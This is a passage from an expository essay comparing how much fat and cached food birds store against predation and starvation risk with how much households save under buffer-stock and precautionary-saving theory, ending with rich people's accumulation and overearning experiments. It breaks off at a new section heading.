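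The exponential term suits an animal that faces runs of days without food. Suppose a unit of fat lasts one day, and a day without food has a 61% chance of being followed by another. The chance that a shortage outlasts n units of fat is then about 0.61^n, or exp(−0.5n), so k is 0.5.

Another unit of fat is worth carrying as long as it lowers the risk of starving by more than it raises the risk from predators. The reduction is ak·exp(−kx) and the increase is c. They are equal at

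x* = (1/k) × ln(ak/c).

If a is 1, k is 0.5 and c is 0.001, the best amount of fat is 12.4 units. An animal carrying that much has a 0.2% risk of starving and a 1.2% risk of being killed by a predator.

Reducing c, the penalty for storage, raises the best amount only slowly. A tenfold cut raises it from 12.4 to 17.0 units, and each further tenfold cut adds another 4.6. For the best amount to reach 100 units, c would have to be about ten billion billion times smaller. The limit disappears only when c is exactly zero, because every extra unit then slightly lowers the risk of dying and has no drawback.

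The formula also shows that too little fat is worse than too much. Carrying 4 units more than the best amount adds 0.0023 to the risk of dying, whereas carrying 4 units less adds 0.0088, nearly four times as much. The difference grows with the size of the error. Carrying twice the best amount adds only about 0.010 to the risk, but an animal with no fat is certain to die.

If storing fat does a tenth as much harm, errors of 4 units in either direction also do a tenth as much harm. The animal may still have a best level of fat, but exceeding it does so little harm that natural selection would only weakly keep the animal at that level.

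### Shortages with no typical length

The exponential curve assumes that a shortage that has lasted twenty days is no more likely to continue than one that has lasted two. But a famine that has lasted a year may have a cause that will keep it going for another. A power law describes this kind of risk. In its simplest form, the risk of starving with a store of size x is b/x, so an animal has to double its store to halve the risk. With the exponential curve above, 1.4 extra units halve the risk however large the store already is.

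The best amount under the power law is the square root of b/c. Setting b to 0.155 makes both curves start from the same best amount, 12.4 units, so they can be compared directly as storage becomes less burdensome.

| Cost of carrying one unit (c) | Best store, exponential risk | Best store, power-law risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.0001 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| 0.00001 | 21.6 | 124 |
| 0.000001 | 26.2 | 394 |

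When the penalty for carrying fat falls tenfold, the store grows by 4.6 units in the exponential column but becomes 3.2 times as large in the power-law column. The difference comes from the rare, very long shortages. At 30 units, the exponential animal's risk of starving is about 3 in 10 million, so more fat would reduce it very little, while the power-law animal's risk is still about 5 in 1,000.

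These figures also depend on how the danger of carrying fat rises with the size of the store. If it rises with the square of the store, a tenfold fall in danger at every store size multiplies the power-law store by about 2.2 instead of 3.2.

Under the power law, the best store is still finite if storing has any drawback at all. But if the drawback is very small, that store may be larger than the animal could ever gather, and its behaviour would then look the same as open-ended accumulation. This is more likely for stores outside the body than for body fat, since there is a fairly strict limit to how much fat a small bird can hold.

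### From an amount of fat to a rule for behaviour

An animal can only choose what to do next, and how much food it finds depends partly on luck, so it cannot set its fat level directly, although the formula assumes it can. Biologists handle this with state-dependent optimisation, which works out the best action for every level of reserves the animal might have, starting at the end of the period and moving backwards.

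Suppose a bird burns one unit of fat each time step and starves if it finishes a step with none. Resting is safe but brings no food. Foraging has a 40% chance of providing a three-unit meal and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in death. With one step left, a bird with 1 unit has to forage, because it will starve if it rests. Foraging gives it about a 40% chance of surviving. A bird with 2 units should rest.

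With two steps left, a bird with 2 units should forage. If it rests, it enters the last step with 1 unit and a 40% chance of surviving. If it forages now, it gets two chances to find food, and its chance of surviving rises to 64%. A bird with 3 units can safely rest through both steps. A computer repeats this calculation over longer periods until adding another step no longer changes the best action at any level of reserves.

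In 2016, Higginson and colleagues used this kind of method to study a generic animal that chooses between foraging and resting in a refuge. In each time step, a foraging animal has a 40% chance of finding food, in meals of varying size, and a baseline 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked. A predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with empty reserves, and fatter animals burn more energy. The best strategy minimises total deaths from starvation and predation.

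That strategy turned out to be a single threshold. The animal should forage when it has 19 units or fewer and rest when it has more, rather than slow down gradually as its store fills, as Fantino and Cabanac's rats did. A large meal can carry it past the threshold, and a run of bad luck can leave it far below. Animals that follow the same rule therefore differ in fatness at any given moment, and an animal that is fat now may soon be thin.

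The researchers then varied the threshold. Survival fell steeply when the threshold was too low and gently when it was too high. They found the same asymmetry when they added famines whose lengths followed an exponential or a normal distribution, and when the danger from predators rose steeply with fat. Very long famines are extremely rare in both distributions, so these checks do not cover power-law famines. Higginson and colleagues conclude that selection against excess fat is usually weak and that tempting food could easily overcome it, which matters for theories of human obesity.

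The threshold also depended on the risks of predation and food shortage. With no predators, it became very high, and starvation became extremely rare. With no risk of a food shortage, the best reserve was the smallest that would keep the animal alive. If switching between activities was dangerous, the best strategy had two thresholds instead of one.

Predators caused most of the deaths in every realistic version of the model, as they do in the worked illustration. The risk of starvation still affects how much fat the animals carry. Starvation is rare because they carry enough fat to avoid it, and they accept a higher risk from predators to do so.

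These models identify the best behaviour for survival, but they do not explain how an animal carries it out. Birds might sense danger and adjust their threshold within days. Or they might inherit a fixed threshold that suited their ancestors, in which case removing the predators would not change their weight until the population evolved.

### Great tits and the return of the sparrowhawk

Changes in the number of British sparrowhawks provided an accidental test. The sparrowhawk, a small bird of prey, is one of the main predators of tits. Pesticides drastically reduced its numbers in the 1960s, and it recovered after the government restricted their use. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (1995), linked changes in the weight of British great tits since 1950 to the hawk's decline and recovery.

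Great tits became lighter in each region when the hawks returned there, which makes a nationwide cause such as the weather less likely. Gosler and colleagues also found that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, which would not be explained by hawks catching the heaviest birds. The tits' level of fat was therefore at least partly flexible, so it could change without the population evolving.

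A much larger analysis, *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* (Furness and Robinson, 2018), gives weaker support. It used more than 900,000 records of great, blue and coal tits caught between 1965 and 2017. Winter weight fell in all three species over that period. Adult great tits became about a gram, or 5%, lighter, although changes in the time of day when people caught the birds may explain some of this.

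Tits were lighter when there were more sparrowhawks, but the effect was tiny. In an average winter around 2000, typical variation in temperature changed the birds' weight about 24 times as much as typical variation in hawk numbers did. Hawks had a stronger effect in earlier years, but in the same model the effect of temperature in 1980 was still about six times that of hawks. The tits also kept getting lighter after hawk numbers levelled off in the 1990s, and they lost weight only in winter, although hawks hunt all year.

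Furness and Robinson suggest that warmer winters and garden feeders have made starvation less likely. This would still support Lima's trade-off, since a bird less likely to starve should carry less fat, but hawks would not be the main reason for the long decline. Their hawk data begin only in December 1974, so they cannot show how tits responded when the hawks disappeared.

*Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* (2010) cites similar declines in midwinter fat among shorebirds and forest birds. Researchers have linked these declines to the recovery of birds of prey after the pesticide DDT was banned. Milder winters might also explain the shorebirds' loss of fat, but garden feeders cannot, because shorebirds do not visit them.

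The theory also requires fat to make a bird easier to catch. *Non-lethal effects of predation in birds* (Cresswell, 2008) reports that fatter blackcaps and robins were substantially worse at escaping model predators in experiments. However, Vinken cites an experiment in which small amounts of fat did not impair take-off in willow tits. The added risk may be close to zero for the first grams and rise later. If so, a bird should carry at least as much fat as it can without slowing down, and the trade-off would begin only above that amount.

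### When danger makes birds fatter, or changes nothing

Predators can also make birds fatter. A bird that hides from a hawk loses feeding time, which makes its food supply less reliable, so it may need a larger reserve. Cresswell calls this the interrupted-foraging response. The idea is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test, because birds could sensibly either lose or gain weight when there are more predators. A convincing test has to establish in advance whether predators mainly chase the birds or keep them from feeding. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005), a field experiment, found weight changes that were more consistent with the need to fly well than with a change in the time exposed to predators.

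In another experiment, great tits did not change their weight. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, kept 56 wild-caught birds in outdoor cages in Sweden and gave each bird two treatments of five or six days. In one, they frightened the birds with a cardboard falcon, a stuffed sparrowhawk and stoat, alarm calls and people chasing them. In the other, they halved the food, cut it to a quarter for the last two days, and took the tray away at unpredictable times.

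The birds' average weight stayed the same in both treatments, but their resting energy use fell by about 7% when food was short. They used less energy instead of building up a larger reserve. Lima's trade-off leaves out this option. An animal that can lower its energy use may need less fat than the models predict.

One limitation of the experiment is that the birds had unlimited food before the treatments, so half rations may still have been nearly enough. Broggi and Nilsson also point out that birds may respond to different predators in opposite ways, so a mixture of threats could hide both responses. Still, the result shows that danger does not reliably make a bird leaner within a week.

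### Hidden food in place of fat

Since hidden food adds no weight, a bird with good caches should need less fat. In the worked illustration, suppose that the animal also has h units of hidden food and can recover a proportion p of them in a shortage. The best amount of fat becomes

x* = (1/k) × ln(ak/c) − ph.

If the animal has 10 units hidden and can recover half of them, its best amount of fat falls from 12.4 units to 7.4. Taking away the caches should make it fatter again.

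Pravosudov and Grubb (1998), in *Management of fat reserves in tufted titmice (Parus bicolor)*, tested this by preventing titmice, North American relatives of the tits, from caching. The birds' average, midday and evening weights were no higher than in two control periods, and they gained weight through the day in the same pattern. Pravosudov and Grubb conclude that titmice manage their fat independently of their caches.

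One possible reason is that caches cannot replace fat at night. A small bird does not feed in the dark, and the food in its gut will not last until morning, so it has to burn fat. Goulart and colleagues note that a chickadee's daily weight gain and loss alone can exceed 10% of its body weight. Caches could replace only the extra fat that a bird carries in case it finds no food the next morning. If that margin is small, a bird that loses its caches has little reason to get much fatter.

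Vinken looked for the same substitution in wild birds, using 297,078 British records of coal tits, great tits and blue tits caught between October and March. Only coal tits hoard food. She used weight, corrected for wing length, as a measure of fat. Coal tits put on slightly less weight for the winter than the other two species, as the theory predicts.

The difference was very small, and Vinken doubts that it matters biologically. Adding the time of day to her statistical model raised the share of variation in weight it explained from 2.4% to 15.0%, while allowing for differences between the species raised it only from 15.1% to 15.6%. The coal tit was the only hoarding species in the comparison, so something about it other than hoarding could also explain the difference. Earlier studies of winter fattening in hoarding birds had mixed results, as one would expect if the true effect is close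 to zero.

Fat might also influence caching. Vinken cites experiments in which fatter birds were less likely to store food when it was abundant. This suggests that having more body fat can slow the growth of a food cache. But hungry birds also cached less, so caching does not simply fall as fat increases.

A shortage of food does not seem to explain why autumn caching ends. For Vinken's study, more than 600 volunteers in Britain and North America watched tits and chickadees at garden feeders. Caching peaked slightly later than in earlier studies of birds without feeders, but it still declined over the winter. The volunteers could not follow every bird that flew off with food, so the timing of the peak is uncertain.

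When researchers stole Carolina chickadees' seeds, the birds cached more seeds, and a larger share of those they found. If caches and fat are substitutes, theft should instead make birds hide less food and put on more fat. Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski knew of no other experiment on this prediction when they wrote *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects* (2001).

Lucas and colleagues explained this with a state-dependent model of a small bird in winter. Every 20 minutes, the bird chooses whether to look for food to eat, look for food to cache, retrieve a cache or rest. When theft is low, the bird does best to replace stolen seeds by caching more. But caching takes energy and leaves less time to rest in safety. Once theft is high enough, rest is more valuable than another cache and the bird should cache less, so caching peaks at intermediate levels of theft.

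In this model, a hundredfold change in the chance of meeting a predator barely altered how much fat the birds should carry, as long as they were caching. Furness and Robinson found a small effect of hawks, but this does not clearly test the prediction because they estimated the effect for coal tits and the two non-hoarding species together.

The model also limited caches to 300 items. Lucas and colleagues raised the limit to 400 and the results did not change, whereas birds storing without limit would have built larger caches. The hidden food added nothing to the birds' weight, but the time needed to gather it was enough to make them stop. However, the model describes birds that store relatively little for short periods, so the result may not apply to a willow tit that hides tens of thousands of items in autumn.

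## Saving against bad times: the economics of the 1990s and its tests

Households also save against bad times, and economists have studied how much of their saving is a response to uncertainty. They call this part precautionary saving, as opposed to saving for something predictable, such as retirement.

### A two-year example

Suppose a worker earns $35,000 this year and expects to earn exactly the same next year. Her savings earn no interest, and she cares equally about both years. She has no reason to save. Now suppose that next year's income will be either $15,000 or $55,000, with equal chances. The average is still $35,000, but she may want to save.

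Economists describe the satisfaction a person gets from spending an amount c with a utility function, u(c), often the logarithm of c. Marginal utility is the satisfaction added by one more unit of spending. With the logarithm, it is about 1/c, so an extra unit matters more when she is spending less.

If she saves nothing, her marginal utility this year is 1/35, or 0.029, with money measured in thousands of dollars. Next year it will be 1/15 or 1/55, which averages 0.042. An extra dollar is worth more to her next year, on average, so she should save some. If she saves $5,000, her marginal utility is 1/30 this year and either 1/20 or 1/60 next year, which also averages 1/30, so she has no reason to save more. The whole $5,000 is precautionary, because she would have saved nothing if her income were certain.

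She saves because losing $20,000 raises the value of money to her by more than gaining $20,000 lowers it. On a graph, her marginal utility falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Hayne Leland identified this condition in 1968, and in 1990 Miles Kimball named the tendency prudence and measured it as

prudence = −u′′′(c)/u′′(c).

Here u′′ is the slope of marginal utility and u′′′ is the rate at which that slope changes. Prudence differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse person would pay to get rid of a risk, while a prudent person saves more when she has to live with it. In the two-year example, if the risk is small,

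precautionary saving ≈ ¼ × prudence × variance of next year's income.

For logarithmic utility, prudence is 2/c. The variance is 400, so the formula gives about $5,700, close to the exact answer of $5,000. If the risk stays at $20,000, her precautionary saving shrinks as she gets richer but never reaches zero. If she earned $350,000, she would save only about $570.

### A person who can have enough

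Now suppose that her satisfaction is quadratic and peaks when she spends an amount B:

u(c) = −½(B − c)².

Her marginal utility is B − c, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at B, much as the hoarding of Fantino and Cabanac's rats fell to zero at a certain body weight. If B is $60,000 and she saves nothing, her marginal utility is 25 this year and either 45 or 5 next year, which also averages 25. She therefore saves nothing extra, however much she dislikes the risk. On a straight line, the bad outcome raises the value of money by exactly as much as the good outcome lowers it, so u′′′ and prudence are both zero.

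This result depends on marginal utility continuing to fall in a straight line below zero. Suppose instead that B is only $50,000 and that she can give away any surplus. In a good year she has $5,000 more than she needs, but the extra is harmless, so her marginal utility is zero rather than −5. Without saving, her marginal utility would be 15 this year and average 17.5 next year, so she saves about $1,700. Even a need that can be fully satisfied can lead to precautionary saving, as long as having too much is harmless.

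Duffy and Orland (2025) describe another exception in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*. People who expect that they won't be able to borrow in a bad year may save in advance even if they are not prudent.

### The buffer-stock model

The two-year example shows why people save, but not whether they ever stop. In the buffer-stock model, they stop because they are also impatient, meaning they would rather spend now than later. Impatience makes them want to run their wealth down, while fear of a bad year makes them want to build it up. The fear weakens as their wealth grows, and the level of wealth at which the two balance is the target. A household saves when its wealth is below the target and spends more than it earns when its wealth is above it.

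Angus Deaton introduced the term in 1991, in a study of impatient people who cannot borrow and whose income varies temporarily from year to year. He found that such people never build up a buffer if every change in their income is permanent. Christopher Carroll showed in 1992 that people may keep a buffer even when they are allowed to borrow. In his model, income occasionally falls to zero, and people avoid debt because it could leave them with nothing to live on.

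Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, set out how impatient a household has to be. Let R be the gross return on saving (1.03 if the interest rate is 3%). Let β be the weight the household gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and γ its risk aversion. Let G̃ be the factor by which its permanent income, meaning its normal income without temporary ups and downs, grows from one year to the next. A target exists if

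the average of (Rβ)^(1/γ) / G̃ is less than 1.

The numerator is the rate at which the household would choose to increase its spending if it faced no uncertainty, so the condition roughly requires income to grow faster than that. If R is 1.03, β is 0.96, γ is 2 and permanent income grows by exactly 2% a year, the fraction is 0.975. This is below 1, so there is a target.

Uncertainty about permanent income can remove the target. If permanent income is either 10% above or 10% below its expected level each year, the average is 0.985 and the condition still holds. With swings of 20%, the average is 1.016 and the condition fails. This happens because the target is a ratio of resources to permanent income, and a 20% fall in permanent income raises that ratio by 25% even if the household saves nothing. Carroll and Shanker show that the ratio for a whole population can still be stable, because households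 whose income has fallen make up a smaller share of the total.

Because the target is a ratio of wealth to income, the amount a household wants to hold rises with its income. If its income grows by 2% a year, so does the buffer it wants. Its wealth may rise for decades while it follows a target the whole time, as a sparrow does when it fattens in autumn.

### Saving without a limit

Savers who are not impatient enough may have no target level of wealth. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, proved that in this case wealth and spending eventually exceed any limit.

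Their saver lives forever and maximises the expected sum of βᵗu(cₜ), where cₜ is spending in period t and β is between 0 and 1. Utility is continuous, increasing, strictly concave and bounded. In other words, more spending always adds some satisfaction, each addition is smaller than the last, and total satisfaction never exceeds some ceiling. Income is never negative, and the saver cannot borrow, although the proof also covers other borrowing limits. If aₜ is wealth including current income xₜ, then

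aₜ₊₁ = R(aₜ − cₜ) + xₜ₊₁.

For a constant return R, the theorem has two cases:

- If βR is greater than 1, spending grows without bound with probability 1, provided that the saver has some chance of ever receiving an income.
- If βR equals 1, the same is true provided that income stays uncertain enough. There must be some number ε greater than zero such that, whatever has happened so far, the present value of current and future income has a probability of less than 1 − ε of falling within any given range of width ε.

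The uncertainty condition means that lifetime income never becomes almost predictable. An income set by a coin toss each year at either $15,000 or $55,000 satisfies it. Wealth also grows without bound in both cases, since nobody can spend more than they have.

In the second case, where βR equals 1, a saver with a guaranteed income of $35,000 a year spends all of it every year. But if her income varies around that average, her wealth eventually exceeds any given amount.

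The proof tracks how much one more dollar of wealth is worth to the saver. When βR equals 1, she spends so that this value is never expected to rise, and it can't fall below zero. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob shows that such a quantity must eventually settle toward a finite value.

The value of another dollar to her has to settle at zero. If it settled above zero, her spending would settle at a fixed amount, and every surprise in her income would go into her wealth. Her wealth would then either run out, so that she could not keep spending that amount, or grow so large that she ought to spend more. Either outcome contradicts the assumption that her spending stays fixed. Because more spending always adds some satisfaction, the value of another dollar can settle at zero only if her spending grows without limit.

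Chamberlain and Wilson warn against explaining this simply as the result of caution. In their example, a person with quadratic utility plans for a fixed number of years, and her income changes by a random percentage each year. She spends exactly what she earns, however uncertain her income is. They admit that every explanation they could find for the case with infinitely many years relies on Doob's theorem.

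The theorem also doesn't specify how fast wealth grows. If βR is greater than 1, wealth can grow by a steady percentage every year. If βR equals 1, precaution is the only reason to keep accumulating, and it weakens as the saver gets richer. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that she adds k/W to her wealth W each year. Starting from almost nothing, she has about √(2kt) after t years, so it takes four times as long to become twice as rich. This is not open-ended accumulation in the strict sense, because her saving slows as her wealth grows, but her wealth has no upper limit.

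### If wants can be fully satisfied

Chamberlain and Wilson describe their saver's spending as converging to "bliss", the point where more spending adds nothing to her satisfaction. She would reach that point only at infinite spending. If a finite amount were enough to satisfy her fully, the same reasoning suggests that her spending should rise to that amount and no further.

The savings this requires can still be very large. Suppose βR equals 1, the interest rate is 3%, and the worker is fully satisfied when she spends $60,000 a year. In the worst case she earns $15,000 every year, so she needs $45,000 a year in interest to be completely safe. That takes savings of $1.5 million, or 43 times her average income.

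Her wealth may keep growing even then, although she doesn't want a larger store. With $1.5 million and an average income of $35,000, she has on average $20,000 a year left over after spending all she wants. Unless she gives it away, it stays in her account and earns more interest.

An impatient person would usually stop adding to their savings well before they were completely safe. Impatience limits savings much as predators limit fat in the formula for fat storage, where the best amount of fat also has no limit if carrying it is harmless. Whether real households have a savings target therefore depends largely on how impatient they are, which economists can only infer from behaviour.

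### The buffer people want

Researchers can find out whether households have a savings target by asking them. Kennickell and Lusardi (2005), in *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, used a question from the 1995 and 1998 US Survey of Consumer Finances about how much savings families thought they needed for emergencies and other unexpected events.

Almost every household wanted a buffer of savings, but most wanted a small one, and a few wanted far more. The median target was 14% of a normal year's income, or about seven weeks' worth. It was $5,000 for working households without a business, $7,600 for older households and $10,000 for business owners.

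American households became much wealthier between 1995 and 1998 as share and house prices rose, yet the savings buffer they said they wanted hardly changed. It should have grown if people simply wanted more whenever they had more. This is good evidence that the desired buffer is limited, although it does not show that people stop saving when they reach it.

Jappelli and Pistaferri (2023), in *Permanent Income Shocks, Target Wealth, and the Wealth Gap*, tested whether people adjust their saving, using a similar question from Italian surveys that interviewed many of the same households repeatedly between 2002 and 2016. The median household wanted about €20,000 in savings, or 91% of a year's income. When a household's permanent income changed, its savings target changed by about the same percentage, as the buffer-stock model predicts.

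Households also moved towards their targets, closing about a tenth of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half the gap takes six or seven years. They adjusted faster when they were below their targets than when they were above them. Jappelli and Pistaferri found a similar speed and the same asymmetry when they simulated the buffer-stock model.

This is the closest equivalent in household finance to adding food to a hamster's larder, but it is not an experiment. Errors in reported wealth can also make households seem to return to a target, because an amount reported too high in one survey will tend to be lower in the next. An earlier study by the same two economists and Mario Padula found that households with less than their target did not consistently expect to save, and those with more did not consistently expect to draw their wealth down.

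### How much wealth comes from precaution

Estimates of the share of wealth that people hold because of uncertainty range from about 2% to 50%. Carroll and Andrew Samwick produced one of the highest in *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1998). They estimated how wealth varied with income uncertainty among American households, then calculated that the households in their sample would have held 39 to 46% less wealth if everyone's income had been as secure as that of the safest group.

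Kennickell and Lusardi added up the buffers that people said they wanted and got a much lower figure: 8% of total household wealth, or 20% of financial wealth. Ziegelmeyer used a similar question in Germany between 2005 and 2007 and also concluded that the share was low or at most moderate.

Business owners may account for much of the disagreement. Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, point out that owners have unusually variable incomes and hold more wealth for reasons unrelated to precaution. A study that combines them with other households can overstate precautionary saving by counting the value of a family firm as emergency savings. Estimates can also be too low, because cautious people may choose secure jobs and still save a lot, which makes risk appear to have little effect on saving.

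The higher estimates and the survey answers also measure different things. Money saved for retirement can also pay for an emergency. People asked about emergencies may leave that money out, while a statistical comparison may count it. The survey answers are the better guide to how large a buffer people aim for, and they imply that most household wealth is held for other reasons.

### Weak responses to income risk

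If uncertainty about income drives saving, people with less secure incomes should save more. Kennickell and Lusardi found some support for this, since working people in states with higher unemployment wanted larger savings buffers. But *Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving*, by Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese, found that uncertainty about earnings explained only a small part of saving in a 1989 Italian survey.

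Fulford (2015), in *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution*, found that people in the United States who were less sure of their income neither held more liquid savings nor wanted a larger buffer. The same was true of people in occupations with more variable pay. Households rarely gave unemployment as a reason to save and were much more concerned about unexpected expenses. This is evidence against models in which income is the only risk, but not against precautionary saving itself, because unexpected expenses, such as repairing a broken boiler, can also drain savings.

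Duffy and Orland could control income risk directly in the laboratory. They gave paid students a series of three-period "lives" with an average income of 70 in each period. Income varied between 35 and 105 for some students, and only between 60 and 80 for others. The students decided how much to spend in each of the first two periods, and the payment rule meant that an extra unit of spending earned them more when their spending was low. In half the rounds, they could not borrow in the second period.

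The students mostly responded to the amount of risk as the theory predicts. But they did not save more in the first period when they knew they could not borrow in the second. One likely reason is that many avoided debt even when it was allowed, so the ban made little difference. The payment rule rewarded prudence, so the experiment tests whether people can act prudently when they are paid to, not how prudent they naturally are. Three periods are also too few to show whether they would stop saving as their savings grew.

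### Household savings in 2025 and 2026

The newest large US survey is the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), which covered nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025. According to American Banker's *Fed survey*, 63% could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, a share unchanged for three years but below its 2021 peak of 68%. *Emergency Fund Statistics 2026* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve figure of 55% for adults with three months of emergency savings, and Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that this share was unchanged from the year before.

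Over the same period, people became more worried about their jobs, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health* (2026). In the buffer-stock model, greater fear of losing income should make people save more. The flat figures are only weak evidence against this, because households that close a tenth of the gap between their actual and target savings each year would barely have begun to respond.

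The personal saving rate is the share of after-tax income that people do not spend. In October 2026 it was 4.1% in the United States, less than half its average of 8.39% since 1959, according to *美欧居民个人储蓄率持续走低威胁经济稳定* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中金在线. According to Marketplace's *Americans are saving less money* (2026), the rate has fallen because some people can't afford to save now that prices have risen, while others save less because their shares have made them wealthier.

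The second group saves less as its wealth grows, as the buffer-stock model predicts. But its wealth may still be rising, because the official saving rate does not count gains on shares. For households in the first group, low saving does not show whether they have a target, since they may want a larger buffer but be unable to build one.

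## Wealth beyond foreseeable need, from 1998

The typical American household says it wants about seven weeks' income as a buffer for emergencies. The richest households have many times more than any likely emergency would require, and they keep saving. The economist Christopher Carroll, who had helped develop the buffer-stock model of saving, circulated *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* in 1998 and published it in 2000. He concludes that no model in which people save only to pay for later spending, by themselves or their heirs, can explain the saving of the richest 1%.

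### Why caution and patience are not enough

Households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. The buffer-stock model does not predict this, because under the model a household with ten times the income should want a buffer only ten times as large.

Carroll tested a related model by Glenn Hubbard, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes, in which people save for retirement as well as for bad years. The model roughly matches the average wealth of American households, but only because two errors cancel out. The median household has less wealth than the model predicts, and the richest 1% have far more. Making the simulated people slightly less patient corrects most of the first error. Carroll then tested whether more patience could correct the second by having them value next year's spending as much as this year's, instead of 3% less. They saved more, but still far less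 than the real top 1%.

People who save only for their own spending should also run down their wealth before they die, or exchange it for an annuity, which pays an income for life, but the rich appear to do little of either. Carroll calculates that Americans over 65 held an average of 55% of their wealth in annuities and similar forms, counting state pensions and the value of their homes, while the richest 1% held 10%. In the model, 80-year-olds spend their savings fairly quickly, but in surveys from 1983 to 1995, the wealth of the richest levelled off at around age 65 and did not noticeably fall afterwards.

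Each survey included only a few hundred very wealthy households and did not follow them through old age. Rich people who live to 85 may have been richer at 65 than those who died sooner, which would hide some spending. But a lot of spending would have to be hidden for these figures to fit the model.

### Heirs, medical bills and family firms

Few rich people say they save for their children, although that is the obvious explanation for saving more than they are likely to need. In 1992, only 2% of 652 households in the richest 1% named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and 4% put it among their top five. In a three-hour discussion group about saving, eight wealthy people never mentioned leaving an inheritance.

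How people use their money is better evidence than the reasons they give for keeping it. If wealthy old people kept it for their children, those without children should spend more freely. Yet almost none of the childless reported spending more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of wealthy elderly parents. Carroll had too few childless households to trace how their wealth changed with age. However, tax records for people who died in 1982 leaving taxable estates show that the childless had almost exactly as much wealth, on average, as parents.

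Medical bills are a better explanation for moderately wealthy people. Carroll accepts that a small chance of a very expensive illness is a good reason to keep a large sum available instead of buying an annuity. Suppose each member of a couple might need ten years of care at $150,000 a year. Their care would cost $3 million in total, so a couple with that much might sensibly spend very little of it. A couple with $50 million would have $47 million left after paying for the same care.

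Business ownership helps explain how people get rich. The owner of a growing firm often can't borrow all the money it needs, so they reinvest the profits, and their wealth grows with the firm. This explains less well why an 80-year-old who could sell the firm keeps it. Such an owner may want to keep control, but then they value the wealth for something other than what it can buy.

### Wealth as an end in itself

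Carroll's own explanation is that rich people get satisfaction from having wealth as well as from spending it. He calls this the "capitalist spirit", after the sociologist Max Weber. In his simplest example, a person with lifetime wealth w spends c and keeps the rest. One more unit of spending adds 1/c² to the person's satisfaction, and one more unit kept adds 1/(w − c + 1). The person does best when these are equal, which gives

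c² + c = w + 1.

If w is less than 1, the person spends everything. Above that level, the share kept rises with wealth.

| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The model assumes that each extra unit of wealth adds less satisfaction than the one before, but that the satisfaction from each extra unit of spending falls faster. It does not assume great greed. Carroll points out that if Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, earned 10% a year on his investments, he would have had to spend more than $10 million a day to stop getting richer. Carroll excludes houses, art and sports teams from this spending because the buyer still owns something valuable.

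Adding to a bird's fat or a household's buffer becomes less worthwhile as either grows, but in Carroll's model the share saved rises as wealth grows, and approaches 100%. A higher estate tax does little to change this for the very rich. If the tax rises from 40% to 80%, someone with 2 units of wealth goes from saving about a quarter of it to saving nothing, while someone with 109 units raises their spending only from 10.0 to 10.2.

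Explaining why people keep wealth by adding a taste for wealth to a model is close to circular, as Carroll acknowledges. Francis (2008) shows that such a model can still reproduce several facts at once, including the concentration of wealth in the United States and continued saving after retirement. But *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* presents a version flexible enough to include saving for retirement and saving for heirs as special cases, so evidence for either motive would not count against it.

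Carroll supports the assumption with what rich people have said about themselves. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Others spoke of power, or of the good they could do with a fortune, and Andrew Carnegie did give away more than 90% of his. Carroll argues that these motives have nearly the same effect on saving, so they are hard to distinguish in household data. He also quotes the historian Frederic Jaher, who writes that Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, but carried on after reaching it.

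### Working for chocolate

It is hard to show that anyone in real life has earned too much, because they may find a use for the money later. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues removed that possibility in laboratory experiments published in 2013. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. The noise stood for work, and enough presses earned a chocolate. Participants could eat their chocolates afterwards but knew from the start that they could not take any away.

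Participants who received a chocolate for every 20 presses earned an average of 10.7 and ate 4.3. Those who needed 120 presses per chocolate earned an average of 2.5. In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", a tendency to keep earning until tired rather than until one has enough.

The averages only partly fit that definition. The low earners pressed the button about 300 times. If tiredness alone had stopped the high earners, they should also have pressed it about 300 times and earned 15 chocolates. They needed only 86 presses to earn what they ate. They pressed it about 214 times, so the size of their store may have slowed them down, but only well after they had earned enough.

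Two further results make it less likely that some of the surplus was a sensible precaution by people who may not have known in advance how many chocolates they would want. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that when a separate group was asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, the most common answer was four. In another experiment, researchers told some participants after 12 chocolates that they could not earn any more. Those participants listened to less noise and rated themselves happier than the ones who could continue.

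The researchers also ran a version in which participants earned jokes, which they had to read within three minutes. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average, because with more than that the jokes went by too quickly to enjoy. Participants earned 11.3, but those who were first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier. People can evidently work out how much is enough, but they may not do so unless prompted.

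Neither account gives the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise these averages are. Pressing a button in a laboratory also differs from working for a living, and Hsee says only that the results might apply to real work. Still, the experiments show that people can accumulate too much even when the surplus brings no security, status or inheritance.

### Hunger and the desire for money

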